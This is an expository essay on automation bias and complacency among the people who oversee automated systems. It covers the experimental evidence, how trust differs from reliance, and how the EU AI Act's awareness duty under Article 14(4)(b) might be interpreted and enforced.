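# Automation complacency and automation bias: how far awareness measures change trust in automated systems

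## Automation bias, complacency and trust

Automation bias is the tendency to give an automated system's output too much weight, even against other available evidence. Automation complacency is monitoring an automated system less than the situation requires, and so missing its failures or noticing them late. Psychologists first studied both in aviation, as pilots began to spend less time flying the aircraft and more time watching equipment fly it, and later in medicine, process control and military command. The European Union's AI Act addresses automation bias by name, partly by expecting overseers, the people who monitor an automated system and override it where needed, to know that they may rely on it too heavily. This awareness could change how overseers act, how they feel about the system, both or neither, and researchers measure actions and feelings in quite different ways.

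A commission error is acting on a wrong automated recommendation. An omission error is failing to act because the automated system gave no signal. A writer who accepts a spell-checker's replacement for a correctly spelled surname makes a commission error. If the spell-checker misses "form" where she meant "from" and she doesn't reread the line, she makes an omission error. Both count as over-reliance, which means following a system's output, including its silence, when it is wrong. Verification, which means checking the output against independent information before acting on it, would have caught both mistakes.

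Pairing automation bias with commission errors and complacency with omission errors is convenient but imprecise. Some experiments roughly follow this pairing. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues let people get used to a decision aid that worked correctly, then had it fail for the first time by giving either incorrect advice (to trigger automation bias) or no advice (to reveal complacency). But Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019), in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, list omission errors, commission errors and slow responses all as possible results of complacency.

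### The flight-simulation experiment

The term "complacency" came into the field from incident reports. In the 1970s, the coding manual for NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System defined it as a self-satisfaction that can make people less vigilant because they assume, without good grounds, that all is well. Coders had to infer this state of mind from reports written after something had gone wrong. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, looked for it in behaviour instead. Across two experiments, 40 people worked on a PC-based flight simulation in four 30-minute sessions. A technical report for the US Navy by Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, describes the main experiment in more detail, with 24 adults aged 19 to 43.

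Each participant had three jobs at once. They used a joystick to keep a drifting target in the centre of a window, and they switched pumps on and off to hold two fuel tanks at a set level. Software handled the third job, watching four temperature and pressure gauges. Sixteen times in every ten-minute block, a pointer shifted away from its normal position. When the software detected the malfunction, a red light came on and the software corrected the fault within four seconds. When the software missed it, a green "OK" light stayed on, so the participant could find the failure only by looking at the gauges. They had ten seconds to notice the pointer and press the right key.

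The experimenters then varied whether the software's reliability stayed constant. In the constant group, the software detected 14 of the 16 malfunctions in every block (87.5 percent) for half of the participants and 9 of 16 (56.25 percent) for the rest. In the other group, its reliability switched between those two levels every ten minutes.

The groups did not differ significantly in the first block, but the variable-reliability group caught significantly more of the failures in each of the next eleven. Its detection rate passed 80 percent after the fourth block, while the constant-reliability group's rate stayed low. The experimenters switched the automation off for the last 20 minutes, and the constant-reliability group improved but still did not catch up. According to the 1993 article, a substantial gap opened at about 20 minutes under automation. The article's most influential result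 was that people detected failures very efficiently when they had only the gauges to watch, whether the software's reliability was constant or variable.

Within the constant-reliability group, Parasuraman and colleagues found no significant difference in complacency between people whose software missed 2 malfunctions per block and people whose software missed 7. They had predicted that constant reliability would matter, based on the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea that people form a fixed view of a device early on and keep it as long as the device behaves the same way. They had not expected the level of reliability to matter so little. Merritt and colleagues summarise the 1993 article differently, saying that complacency was worst when reliability was both high and constant. They also cite other work in which people detected more failures with a less reliable aid, though still fewer than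 when working by hand. The effect of constant reliability is the firmer finding of this experiment, and the evidence on the effect of the level of reliability is mixed.

Before the first block, the experimenters told every participant that the automation was not completely reliable and that they had to supervise it and deal with whatever it missed. The constant-reliability group still monitored poorly, which shows that complacency can develop in people who have been cautioned. The experiment can't show whether the caution improved monitoring, because it had no uninformed group for comparison. The briefing also told participants to focus their attention on the tracking and fuel tasks, which conflicted with the instruction to supervise the automation.

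### Where attention goes

Researchers had mostly studied the two separately, looking at complacency in people monitoring equipment and automation bias in people taking advice from decision aids. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed both sets of studies and proposed that the two phenomena overlap and that attention is central to both.

The account of complacency starts with an operator who has several tasks and not enough attention for all of them. The manual tasks suffer as soon as she neglects them, while the automated one usually runs well without her, so she shifts her attention to the manual tasks. Each time nothing goes wrong, this seems more sensible, a process psychologists call learned carelessness. When the automation does fail, she is looking away from the display that shows it.

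The sequence is slightly different with a decision aid. The aid supplies an answer, and the person stops there because gathering independent evidence would take effort. Even if contrary evidence exists, she can make a commission error by not looking at it, by looking without taking it in, or by taking it in but giving it less weight than the aid's advice. The first two are failures of attention much like complacency, while the third is a failure of judgement and has less in common with it. This difference matters for any remedy, because an overseer who never opens the patient file or the raw sensor data needs a reason to open it, and that reason will do little for a colleague who reads the file carefully and then believes the machine.

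The 1993 single-task result is good evidence for the attentional account, since complacency disappeared when no other task competed with the gauges for attention. Eye-tracking studies also support it. Merritt and colleagues report that operators who missed automation failures looked less at the part of the screen that displayed the automated process. When some experimenters then moved that display to the centre of the screen, complacency persisted, which suggests that people can have a gauge in front of their eyes without attending to it.

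If attention is limited, the variable-reliability group's better monitoring should have come with worse tracking or fuel management, but Parasuraman and colleagues found no significant difference on either task. The effect may have been too small to detect with 24 participants. Alternatively, the participants may have had spare attention, in which case the constant-reliability group also had some and did not use it to monitor the gauges.

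Researchers also disagree about whether to call any of this a mistake. Parasuraman and Manzey pointed out that looking away from a machine that almost never fails may be rational. In the usual definition, complacency requires a person monitoring an automated system, monitoring that falls below some standard, and a resulting failure of performance. Critics object that this is nearly circular, because the missed failure is treated as both the sign of complacency and its effect. They would rather compare how often a person checks the system with how often she ideally should. That seems right in principle, because an operator who checks at the ideal rate will still sometimes miss a failure, and one who never checks will look competent until the system breaks. But calculating the ideal rate requires knowing how often the system fails, how much harm a missed failure does and how much harm comes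 from neglecting other tasks, and people rarely have all of this information outside a laboratory.

Parasuraman and Manzey also concluded that both experts and novices show automation complacency and automation bias, and that training does not easily reduce either. This conclusion is about how people behave, which is separate from what they think of the system.

### Trust and reliance

*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the situation is uncertain and the individual has something to lose. The agent can be a person or a machine. Reliance is the behaviour of following or using a system's output, whatever the person says about trusting it.

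Lee and See argued that trust guides reliance, especially where a system is too complex for anyone to understand completely, but other factors can also influence reliance. In *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience*, Drnec, Marathe and colleagues (2016) collected cases in which trust and reliance did not match. Some users reported high trust in an automated controller and then chose to work by hand. Others reported low trust but still overused a poor system, particularly under a heavy workload. People may trust a machine but trust themselves more, and those with too much to do may accept help they doubt. Drnec and colleagues concluded that a measured level of trust does not predict how someone will interact with a system. That may be slightly too strong, since at least one experiment cited by Merritt and colleagues found that people who trusted the automation more monitored it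 less effectively. Even with such a link, a course or a warning could change trust without changing how people use the system, or the reverse.

Some authors use "reliance" more narrowly. Drnec and colleagues describe a scheme in which reliance means taking the absence of an alarm as a sign that all is well, and compliance means doing what an alarm or recommendation calls for. Too much reliance leads to omission errors, and too much compliance leads to commission errors. The distinction is useful because different experiences affect the two. Users who often see a system fail to raise an alarm begin to monitor it more, while users who see many false alarms spend time verifying alarms before they respond.

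Researchers measure trust mostly with questionnaires, in which respondents rate their agreement with statements, often on a scale from 1 to 5 or 1 to 7. One six-item questionnaire on the general tendency to trust machines includes the statement "I usually trust machines until there is a reason not to". This general tendency differs from trust in a particular system, and a course might well change trust in the system without changing the general tendency. An older questionnaire on complacency potential, a person's general inclination to monitor too little, has similar items, such as whether one feels safer depositing money at a cash machine than with a human teller.

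Merritt and colleagues thought that such items measured trust more than complacency. They wrote ten new ones about workload and monitoring and tested them on 475 online respondents. Only the monitoring items correlated significantly (0.42 in size) with how often people said they would check an automated system in imagined situations. The older questionnaire and the trust measures added less. But the complacency items and the measure of checking were both self-reports, and the respondents never had a real system to monitor. Merritt and colleagues named eye tracking as the stronger test.

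Reliance leaves traces that a researcher can count:

- how many of the system's failures a person detects, and how quickly, as in the flight simulation;
- how often the person inspects the raw data behind an output, which eye trackers or logs of opened files can record;
- how often the person follows advice that the researcher knows to be wrong.

How often people accept an automated system's errors is the most direct measure of over-reliance, but it works only where somebody knows the right answers. That is easy in an experiment with planted errors and difficult in a working hospital or office. Inspection is easier to record but proves less, because a log can record that an overseer opened a file but not whether she weighed its contents.

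### An invented example

Suppose a software aid recommends paying or refusing 100 insurance claims, and 10 of its recommendations are wrong. Before a course on automation bias, the overseer who reviews them follows 8 of the 10 wrong ones. After the course, she follows 5 of 10 on another 100 comparable claims. Her over-reliance, measured as the share of wrong recommendations she follows, has dropped from 80 to 50 percent, but she rates her trust in the aid at 5.5 out of 7 both times.

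A colleague takes the same course. His trust rating falls from 5.5 to 4, and he starts to talk about the aid with suspicion. His reliance on it stays the same, since he follows 8 of its 10 errors both before and after the course.

An awareness course might change one overseer's answers to a trust questionnaire but not his decisions, and change another's decisions but not her answers. A researcher who measured only trust or only decisions would then reach opposite conclusions about which overseer the course had helped. The claim that awareness training has a limited effect can therefore be checked only if it names an outcome, such as trust, inspection of the raw data, or how often people follow the system's errors. Knowledge is another possible outcome, but even if both overseers could explain automation bias perfectly in a test, that would not show whether the training had changed any of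 the others.

Her unchanged 5.5 is not necessarily a disappointment. Trust is calibrated when it matches how reliable the system is in the case at hand, and an aid that is right 90 times in 100 deserves a good deal of trust. She may have learned to spot the sort of claim the aid gets wrong while her overall opinion of it stayed the same, which would be close to ideal. A single rating cannot show whether her trust is calibrated, because no rule converts 5.5 out of 7 into a percentage of correct recommendations. A researcher interested in calibration would do better to ask her how accurate the aid is on different kinds of claim and compare her estimates with its record.

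Her decisions on the other 90 claims, where the aid was right, also count. Suppose she wrongly overrode 2 of those correct recommendations before the course and, being warier, overrides 10 afterwards. Her total mistakes rise from 10 (8 errors followed and 2 correct recommendations rejected) to 15 (5 and 10), even though her over-reliance has fallen. An overseer could eliminate over-reliance by rejecting every recommendation, so a fall in the number of errors followed shows an improvement only when considered with the number of correct recommendations accepted.

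### Three types of awareness measure

An awareness measure is a notice, warning or training course meant to inform people that they may rely too much on a system. These measures differ greatly in what they could plausibly change.

General information reaches people away from any particular decision, for example in a manual from the provider (the party that develops an AI system or places it on the market) or a staff briefing from the deployer (the organisation that uses it). Lessons in AI literacy (the skills and knowledge people need to use AI systems in an informed way, including knowledge of the risks) also count if they only convey facts. This information is cheap to provide and can reach everyone, but it affects a decision only if the overseer remembers it weeks later and recognises that it applies to the case in front of her.

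Training also lets people practise with the system or a simulation of it, perhaps with planted failures, and find out afterwards what they missed. If their behaviour then improves, it can be hard to tell whether this is because they learned about the tendency or because they experienced the system's failures. The flight simulation gives some reason to think that experience matters on its own, since all participants had the same briefing and the ones who monitored well were those whose software kept changing.

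Warnings at the moment of use appear next to the output, such as a line under an AI system's answer stating that it may contain mistakes. Overseers see the warning as they make the decision, so they don't have to remember it. The weakness is probably repetition. A warning that looks the same under every answer, right or wrong, doesn't help the overseer tell which of the 100 claims to open.

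## What awareness rules require and how they could be enforced

The EU AI Act's rule on automation bias applies to high-risk AI systems. Some systems are high-risk because they are products, or safety components of products, that need an outside safety assessment under EU law, as many medical devices do. Others are high-risk because of how they are used, such as in education, credit scoring or asylum cases. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) cites a European Commission estimate that 5 to 15 percent of AI systems on the EU market are high-risk. A separate, much looser duty on AI literacy covers all AI systems, and the EU loosened it further in July 2026.

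### The oversight duties

The current wording appears on the European Commission's *Article 14* page. Providers must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. They must also supply it to the deployer in a way that enables overseers, "as appropriate and proportionate", to do five things:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies;
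- remain aware of "the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying on the output", or automation bias (Article 14(4)(b));
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation or stop it.

The awareness rule applies in particular to systems that give people information or recommendations for decisions, so its drafters probably had commission errors in mind. The rule does not name automation complacency, but enabling overseers to monitor the system for anomalies serves much the same purpose.

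Awareness of automation bias is the only one of the five items in Article 14(4) that concerns what overseers know about themselves rather than what they can do with the system. The article does not require them to check an output before acting on it. An overseer could be aware of automation bias, in the ordinary sense of the word, and still follow most of a system's errors.

The legislators did require verification for one kind of system, remote biometric identification, which includes recognising faces at a distance. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. EU or national law can lift this requirement for police, border and asylum authorities where it would be disproportionate. An inspector can check compliance by looking for two recorded confirmations, but has no comparable record to check for awareness.

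The legislative history does not explain why the Act names automation bias. The Commission's draft of April 2021 already mentioned it. Laux and Ruschemeier quote an opinion in which the European Parliament mentioned experiments on excessive confidence in AI and called for safety by design and appropriate training, but the final preamble contains no such passage. As far as Laux and Ruschemeier know, Article 14 is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias, and the Act names no other.

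Article 26(2), as set out on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, requires deployers to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The article does not mention automation bias. It also leaves deployers free to organise their own resources when carrying out the oversight measures the provider has indicated, so the deployer largely decides how many cases an overseer handles in a day.

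### AI literacy before and after July 2026

Article 4 applies to the providers and deployers of any AI system, whatever its risk. The *AI literacy* page of the Bundesnetzagentur, one of Germany's regulators, says that this includes general-purpose chatbots and organisations of every size, and that the rule covers the literacy of contractors as well as staff.

*Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), by the law firm Osborne Clarke, compares the original and amended wording. The Act originally required companies to take measures "to ensure, to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy". It now requires measures "to support the development of AI literacy", and a new sentence adds that companies need not guarantee any specific level for any individual. Both versions require companies to take account of people's existing knowledge and the context in which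 they will use the system.

The original duty was already weaker than the word "ensure" suggests. The European Commission stated in its Q&A on that version that companies did not have to measure their employees' knowledge of AI. The Act's definition of AI literacy is also broad enough that a course could plausibly meet it without mentioning automation bias.

The Commission proposed the amending regulation on 19 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation including organisational requirement entered into force* (2026). AI literacy was an important subject in the negotiations. In *EU AI Act* (2026), AI Campus welcomed the fact that Article 4 survived, which suggests that its removal had been a real possibility. AI Campus is a learning platform, so it has an interest in companies having to train people. Parliament adopted its position on 16 June 2026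 and the Council followed on 29 June. The agreed text keeps a binding duty on companies.

The legislators gave their reasons in the preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). Stakeholders had told them that a strict duty would not suit every kind of company, and data indicated that it added to the compliance burden, particularly for smaller firms. The legislators did not claim in the preamble that literacy training changes how people use AI, or that it fails to.

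The original version of Article 4 applied from 2 February 2025, but regulators never had a chance to enforce it. Ropes & Gray's *Five Takeaways from the EU Commission's AI Literacy Q&As* reports the Commission's position that regulators would begin enforcing the article only on 3 August 2026. The amended version replaced the original a week before that, on 27 July. Private parties could have gone to court sooner.

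Under the new wording, a regulator can ask what a company has done to support literacy and look at course materials or attendance records. A company whose staff attended a sensible course would probably have complied, even if they learned nothing from it. Fines are possible in at least some cases. The amending regulation lets the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises certain systems built on general-purpose models, fine the companies it supervises for breaching any applicable provision of the Act. As worded, this power covers Article 4.

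### When the high-risk duties begin

Articles 14 and 26 are law but do not yet apply. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, and to 2 August 2028 for those that are high-risk as products or safety components. No regulator has therefore been able to enforce the awareness rule, and any account of how it will work in practice is a prediction.

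Even after those dates, the rules will not cover many systems, because a system already on the market when the duties begin falls under them only if its design later changes significantly. This exemption covers every unit of the same type and model. If a provider sold the first unit of a credit-scoring system in early 2027 and has not significantly changed the design since, a bank could buy the system in 2029 and Articles 14 and 26 would not apply. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design has not changed.

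For aviation, the Commission must instead take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it adopts rules under civil aviation law. The amending regulation also moved machinery to a separate regime, and corresponding requirements are due by August 2028. For other products, the Commission may limit individual duties, including those in Article 14, where product law already gives equal or better protection.

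The Act also exempts listed uses from high-risk status if the system poses no significant risk of harm, which providers assess themselves before the system goes on sale. One condition for the exemption covers systems that are not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review. Laux and Ruschemeier object that people may over-rely on a system meant only to support them, and that it is unclear how anyone could prove the system had not influenced their decision. A provider's belief that its system only assists people would then exempt it from the rule on over-reliance. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest making providers consider the Article 14(4)(b) safeguards in their self-assessment. The EU did not require this in 2026, but providers must still document their reasoning, and authorities can ask to see it.

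### Why the awareness duty names providers

The EU modelled much of the Act on product safety law, which places most duties on whoever makes the product. This fits the causes of automation bias that a provider controls, such as the interface, how the system presents its recommendations, and the instructions. Laux and Ruschemeier list many other causes that a provider cannot control, including an overseer's workload, tiredness and training, and whether she has to answer for the outcome. Automation bias occurs at the deployer's premises, often for reasons the deployer controls, but Article 14(4)(b) covers only what the provider must supply.

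Poland's public employment service shows how much can depend on the deployer. According to the European Data Protection Supervisor's *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), an algorithm used between 2014 and 2019 sorted job seekers into three categories that determined how much help they received. Advisers could override it, but they had heavy caseloads, too little training and no clear guidance on when to do so. Some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. A notice about automation bias in the software would have done little to help an adviser who already doubted a category but was not allowed to change it.

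Laux and Ruschemeier try to close this gap by reading the two articles together. Article 26(2) requires overseers to have the necessary training and support, and under Article 14 overseers need to be aware of automation bias. They conclude that deployers should also have to enable this awareness, at least where they control the causes of the bias. This reading seems fair, and they call it plausible without claiming that the text compels it. A deployer could reply that the legislators named automation bias in Article 14 but not in Article 26.

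There is also a risk that providers will treat Article 14(4)(b) as only a duty to notify. A paragraph in the manual that defines automation bias and asks users to remain vigilant would be easy to write, and the provider could show it to an inspector. But such general information would help only an overseer who remembered it at the right moment. The word "enabled" partly supports this minimal reading, because telling people something can be enough to enable them to know it.

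### Proving that an overseer was biased

The rule could be enforceable even though awareness is a state of mind, since criminal courts regularly establish intent. Laux and Ruschemeier think that a lack of awareness could in principle expose a provider to a substantial fine. They think it would be harder to prove that automation bias occurred at all. A legal case usually concerns one decision or a few, and a single decision is rarely enough to show bias.

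The invented insurance overseer followed 80 percent of the aid's errors before her course and 50 percent afterwards. If a court sees only one error that she followed, it has weak evidence of which rate applied, because following that error is only 1.6 times as likely at the higher rate. Ten errors give stronger evidence. Someone with a rate of 50 percent would follow eight or more of them only about 5 percent of the time, compared with about 68 percent for someone with a rate of 80 percent (assuming that each error is equally hard to spot). But if the aid is right in 90 of every 100 cases, collecting ten errors takes about 100 cases, and somebody has to establish which ten were errors.

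Even then, she might have made the same mistakes without the aid. Separating the aid's influence from ordinary human error would require comparing her decisions with and without its recommendations, which is why psychologists mostly study automation bias in experiments. Laux and Ruschemeier expect that re-enacting a workplace this way for a lawsuit would usually cost too much. A standard test of susceptibility to automation bias might be cheaper, but none exists that a court could rely on. They also cite the Implicit Association Test, a computer task intended to detect unconscious prejudice, as a reason for caution about such tests, because psychologists still dispute how well it predicts behavior.

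That leaves expert testimony about the conditions in which the overseer worked. An expert could review what she was told about automation bias and check the time stamps on her decisions. If she approved long files within seconds, this would suggest that she had not read them, even if she knew about the risk. Experts would have some records to examine, because the Act requires deployers to keep a high-risk system's automatic logs for at least six months where they control them. In cases that depended on uncertain science, the EU's Court of Justice has considered experts' credentials and whether they worked for public or private institutions. Laux and Ruschemeier therefore expect research from public or otherwise independent institutions to carry more weight.

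All of this assumes someone can say what the right decision would have been. Laux and Ruschemeier borrow an example from the psychologist Markus Langer and colleagues in which an AI system selects candidates for job interviews. The provider treats a result as unfair if one group's selection rate falls below 80 percent of the highest group's rate. Ten men and ten women apply, and the system selects four men and three women. The women's rate is 75 percent of the men's, so the result fails the provider's test, although selecting one more woman would have made the rates equal.

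The overseer might look at the seven candidates and reasonably conclude that the selection was fair. The provider's 80 percent rule does not bind her. Her job is to protect the applicants' rights under EU non-discrimination law, which has relied more on context and judicial judgement than on statistical thresholds. If people can reasonably disagree about whether the list was fair, they can also disagree about whether accepting it was over-reliance. The problem is worse when AI systems assist courts, because the only way to assess whether a judgment was correct is another legal procedure.

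This argument is weaker where the correct answer becomes known later, for example when a biopsy confirms or rules out a tumour that an AI system reported on a scan. Deployers can also create cases with known answers. The EDPS describes X-ray screening software that inserts fictional threat items at unpredictable intervals and then tells the screener whether she caught them. The EDPS presents this as a way to keep people alert, but the records could also serve as evidence because they would contain many decisions with known correct answers. Planted cases may be easier or harder than real ones, and they mainly show whether a person misses things. To test for automation bias, the deployer would also have to plant wrong recommendations.

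### Whether awareness has to work

Under the notification reading, it is unclear what happens if overseers receive the notice and carry on as before. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the provider would then have failed in its duty. Article 14 requires effective oversight, and they think this requirement would be meaningless if nobody had to check whether awareness measures worked. Since awareness is meant to reduce bias, they would treat the occurrence of automation bias as evidence that a provider or deployer had not done enough.

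Article 14 of the EU AI Act only partly supports the view that awareness measures must work in practice. Article 14(1) requires a design that allows effective oversight, but it doesn't require providers to guarantee that every overseer will perform well, and the words "as appropriate and proportionate" limit what providers must do. However, Article 14(4) presents its list as a way to implement the earlier paragraphs, including the one on effective oversight. A provider would struggle to defend a notice as a way of achieving effective oversight if good experiments had shown that such notices change nothing. On this reading, the research on awareness measures is directly relevant to whether a provider has complied.

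A stronger duty could lead overseers to trust the system too little. A provider that fears liability for over-reliance has a reason to make overseers doubt the system, for instance by displaying warnings about its reliability beside correct and incorrect outputs alike. If an overseer then rejected good recommendations, most of the harm would fall on the deployer and on the people affected, some of whom would lose a benefit or a diagnosis that the system had got right. The invented insurance course led to more mistakes overall, but a regulator concerned only with automation bias would have to count it as a success because the overseer followed fewer of the aid's errors.

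Laux and Ruschemeier offer a charitable explanation for this one-sidedness: the legislators may have preferred human mistakes to a gradual transfer of decisions to machines, and accepted some errors to preserve human autonomy. That would be coherent, but the legislators never stated it, and it fits poorly with their declared aim of reducing risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. A patient whose doctor wrongly overrides a correct warning suffers the sort of harm that human oversight is meant to prevent. Whether professionals overcorrect, and by how much, is a question for experiments.

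Data protection law offers another route that depends less on what an overseer knows. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions about people that are based solely on automated processing. In a case about SCHUFA, a German company that calculates credit scores, the Court of Justice considered whether a lender's decision depended decisively on the automated score, even though a person at the bank had formal power to decide. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that a decision can count as automated under the GDPR even if the provider and deployer have met their duties under the AI Act and the overseer is aware of automation bias. Because the SCHUFA test is about reliance, an awareness course would not help a bank whose staff always followed the score. The test is also hard to apply, because an outsider can hardly prove that a person really made the decision.

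### Harmonised standards

What Article 14(4)(b) requires in practice will depend largely on harmonised standards, the technical documents that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. If a provider follows a standard that the EU has officially published for this purpose, authorities presume that its system meets the corresponding requirement. If such a standard accepted a paragraph about automation bias in the manual, notifying users in this way would generally be enough to comply.

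Laux and Ruschemeier propose that the standards include a clause referring to the current state of research on automation bias, and preferably on human-AI interaction in general. The broader wording would also cover algorithm aversion, the tendency to trust an algorithm less than a human even when the algorithm is more accurate. Providers, and ideally deployers, would then have to keep up with the evidence on causes and remedies. The most demanding version would require them to run an experiment on every oversight arrangement to test for automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier doubt that the EU or the standards bodies would accept the cost, and suggest a cheaper alternative, a checklist that psychologists have verified.

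The clause avoids fixing today's understanding in law. It also lets measures that reduce bias without raising awareness of it, such as a lighter workload, count toward compliance, which a duty that covers only awareness may not. But it would oblige companies to follow research whose findings conflict, and a provider could probably find a study to support whatever it already does. A checklist would be easier to enforce, though it might soon become the kind of formality the clause is supposed to prevent.

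The Commission requested standards for the Act in May 2023, but those that might suggest how to raise awareness had not appeared when Laux and Ruschemeier published their article in July 2025. A year later, the European Union gave the delay in standards and other guidance as a main reason for postponing the high-risk duties. The Commission must also issue guidelines on applying several of the Act's articles, including Articles 14 and 26, and these could address automation bias whether or not the standards do.

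Laux and Ruschemeier had put their hopes in standards partly because they thought the EU was unlikely to amend the Act soon. The EU amended it within a year, but kept the awareness requirement in Article 14(4)(b) instead of replacing it with a duty to reduce automation bias. The postponed standards are therefore still the most likely place for a stricter rule.

### The data protection supervisor's advice

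The EDPS paper on human oversight, published in September 2025, is more specific than the Act about what an organisation should do, but it is not binding and offers no legal interpretation. It defines effective oversight by its results, as human involvement that prevents harm or makes decisions fairer and more reliable. This definition is close to the standard that Laux and Ruschemeier find in Article 14.

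The paper argues that awareness alone will not solve automation bias. It says that operators need to know a system's limitations, but that the system should also have safeguards that stop it from working outside its intended function. It recommends that training include examples of the system's failures and how to respond to them, and cites research in which direct exposure to failures during training reduced automation bias. Where time allows, an operator could record her own decision before seeing the system's. The paper also recommends "awareness checkpoints", short prompts or simulated anomalies during the work that show whether an operator is still paying attention. These awareness measures demand much more than a notice does, because the operator has to respond and the organisation can record whether she does.

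An operator also needs the power to act on what she notices. The EDPS lists this as one of four conditions for effective oversight, along with technical means to intervene, access to relevant information and suitable intentions. It cites a 2022 article by Ben Green on the flaws of policies that require human oversight of government algorithms. Only some of these conditions concern knowledge, so an organisation could spend its whole oversight budget on courses and still fail the others.

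Regular outside audits would check how far operators depend on the system. The EDPS gives the example of VioGén, a Spanish system that estimates the risk of further domestic violence. An external audit found that police officers followed its recommendation in 95 percent of cases. The EDPS says this raises questions about the officers' independent judgement but does not settle them. If the system's estimates were nearly always right, a good overseer would also agree with about 95 percent of them. An auditor would need to know what the officers did when the estimate was wrong, which is the same information a court would lack.

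### Certification and trust

The Act could itself increase trust in the systems that overseers are supposed to watch. One of its stated purposes is to promote the uptake of trustworthy AI. Providers of high-risk systems must assess them against the Act's requirements, and they use the CE marking to indicate that a system conforms. An overseer may therefore work with a system that carries this marking but comes with instructions not to trust it too much. She might reasonably give more weight to the marking, since an assessment of the system seems better evidence of its quality than a general remark about human psychology.

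Some extra trust would be justified if the assessment made systems more reliable. But it would be a problem if overseers took the marking to mean that individual outputs needed less checking, because a system can meet every requirement and still be wrong in a particular case.

The EDPS raises a related concern that human oversight can foster over-reliance. People who know that a human supervises a system may assume that it performs reliably and that the supervisor will catch anything unusual. This is plausible, but the paper cites no study that measures the effect. A direct test would give two groups of overseers the same system with the same planted errors, tell only one group that the system had passed an official assessment, and compare their trust ratings and the number of errors they followed. The high-risk duties do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest, so there is no field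 evidence yet on how overseers treat a system certified under them.

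## Why knowing about a bias may not correct it

People who recommend teaching users about automation bias assume that those who know about a bias can correct for it. In 1994 the psychologists Timothy Wilson and Nancy Brekke described what such a correction requires. They were writing about "mental contamination", an unwanted influence on a judgement, as when an applicant's good looks raise an interviewer's opinion of his competence. To correct for it, the interviewer has to notice the influence, want to correct it, know its direction and size, and be able to adjust her opinion. She can fail at any of these steps, and if she overestimates the influence, she may end up just as wrong in the other direction.

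Wilson and Brekke also surveyed experiments in which researchers had warned people about biasing information, and Econlib's blog post *Overcoming Bias* (2010) quotes their findings at length. In some experiments awareness removed the influence entirely, while in others people adjusted too little, too much or not at all. One example of too much adjustment came from priming. People who have kindness on their minds tend to rate a stranger as kinder than they normally would, but when they realised that an arbitrary event had made them think of kindness, they often rated the stranger as less kind than normal. Psychologists have since failed to replicate some well-known priming results, so this example illustrates overcorrection but is not strong evidence for it. Still, the survey is a reason to doubt any general rule that awareness works or that it doesn't.

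### What a notice supplies

A provider might try to satisfy Article 14(4)(b) of the EU AI Act by stating in the manual that people tend to over-rely on systems like this one. An overseer who reads this learns about a general tendency, but she can't tell from it whether she is over-relying on the system for the claim in front of her. Accepting a wrong recommendation feels the same as accepting a right one until the error comes to light, so there is little to alert her.

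The paragraph may do more for her motivation, particularly if it describes the harm an error does and who bears it. The word "over-rely" also implies that she should give the system less weight, but not how much less, and even that advice is right only on average. In the earlier insurance example, 10 of the aid's 100 recommendations were wrong, so an overseer who accepted all 100 would make 10 mistakes. If she then learned the exact error rate and rejected 10 recommendations at random, on average she would catch one error and overturn nine correct recommendations, leaving her with 18 mistakes. An interviewer who knows that she favours good-looking applicants by half a point can subtract half a point from each of them, but the insurance overseer needs information about the individual claims to know which recommendations are wrong.

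Whether she can get that information depends mostly on the deployer, which controls her time, her access to files and her authority to disagree. It also depends on her attention, which she controls less than she may think. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* (Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian, 2017) reviews studies in which people's minds were off the task 24 to 60 percent of the time, sometimes without their noticing. In one flight-simulator study, pilots thought more about unrelated matters when the automation was doing more and they weren't interacting with it. Gouraud and colleagues also cite evidence that nobody can sustain efficient attention for hours. A pilot might therefore read a notice about complacency, believe it, resolve to watch the instruments, and still let her mind wander.

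Doctors who write about diagnostic error list similar requirements. Croskerry (2013) argues that a clinician needs to be aware of a bias, be motivated to change, and know which way the bias skews her judgment. He describes the process as a series of steps, the last of which is maintaining the change. A notice covers only the early steps.

### The bias blind spot

A notice about a bias may also fail because readers think it describes other people. Pronin, Lin and Ross (2002), in *The Bias Blind Spot*, asked 24 Stanford students to rate how strongly they showed each of eight well-documented biases, and how strongly the average American did. On a scale from 1 to 9, the students gave themselves an average of 5.31 and the average American 6.75. The gap was smaller when another class compared themselves with their classmates. In addition, 76 travellers at San Francisco airport claimed to be less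 biased than the people around them.

The follow-up study comes closer to testing the effect of a notice. Ninety-one students compared themselves with other Stanford students on six traits, such as dependability and selfishness, and 79 rated themselves better than average. On the next page, they read that 70 to 80 percent of people do this. The experimenters then asked them how they would score on the most accurate measures available. Only 19 of the 79 (24 percent) thought they had rated themselves too favorably. Most of the others stood by their ratings, and 13 percent of the 79 thought they had been too modest.

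Some of those who stood by their ratings may have been right. But if about half of the 91 were better than average, about 33 of the 79 were not, and well under 33 admitted that they had rated themselves too favourably. The description also made the bias about as easy to admit as a notice can, because it came straight after the biased judgement and presented the bias as normal.

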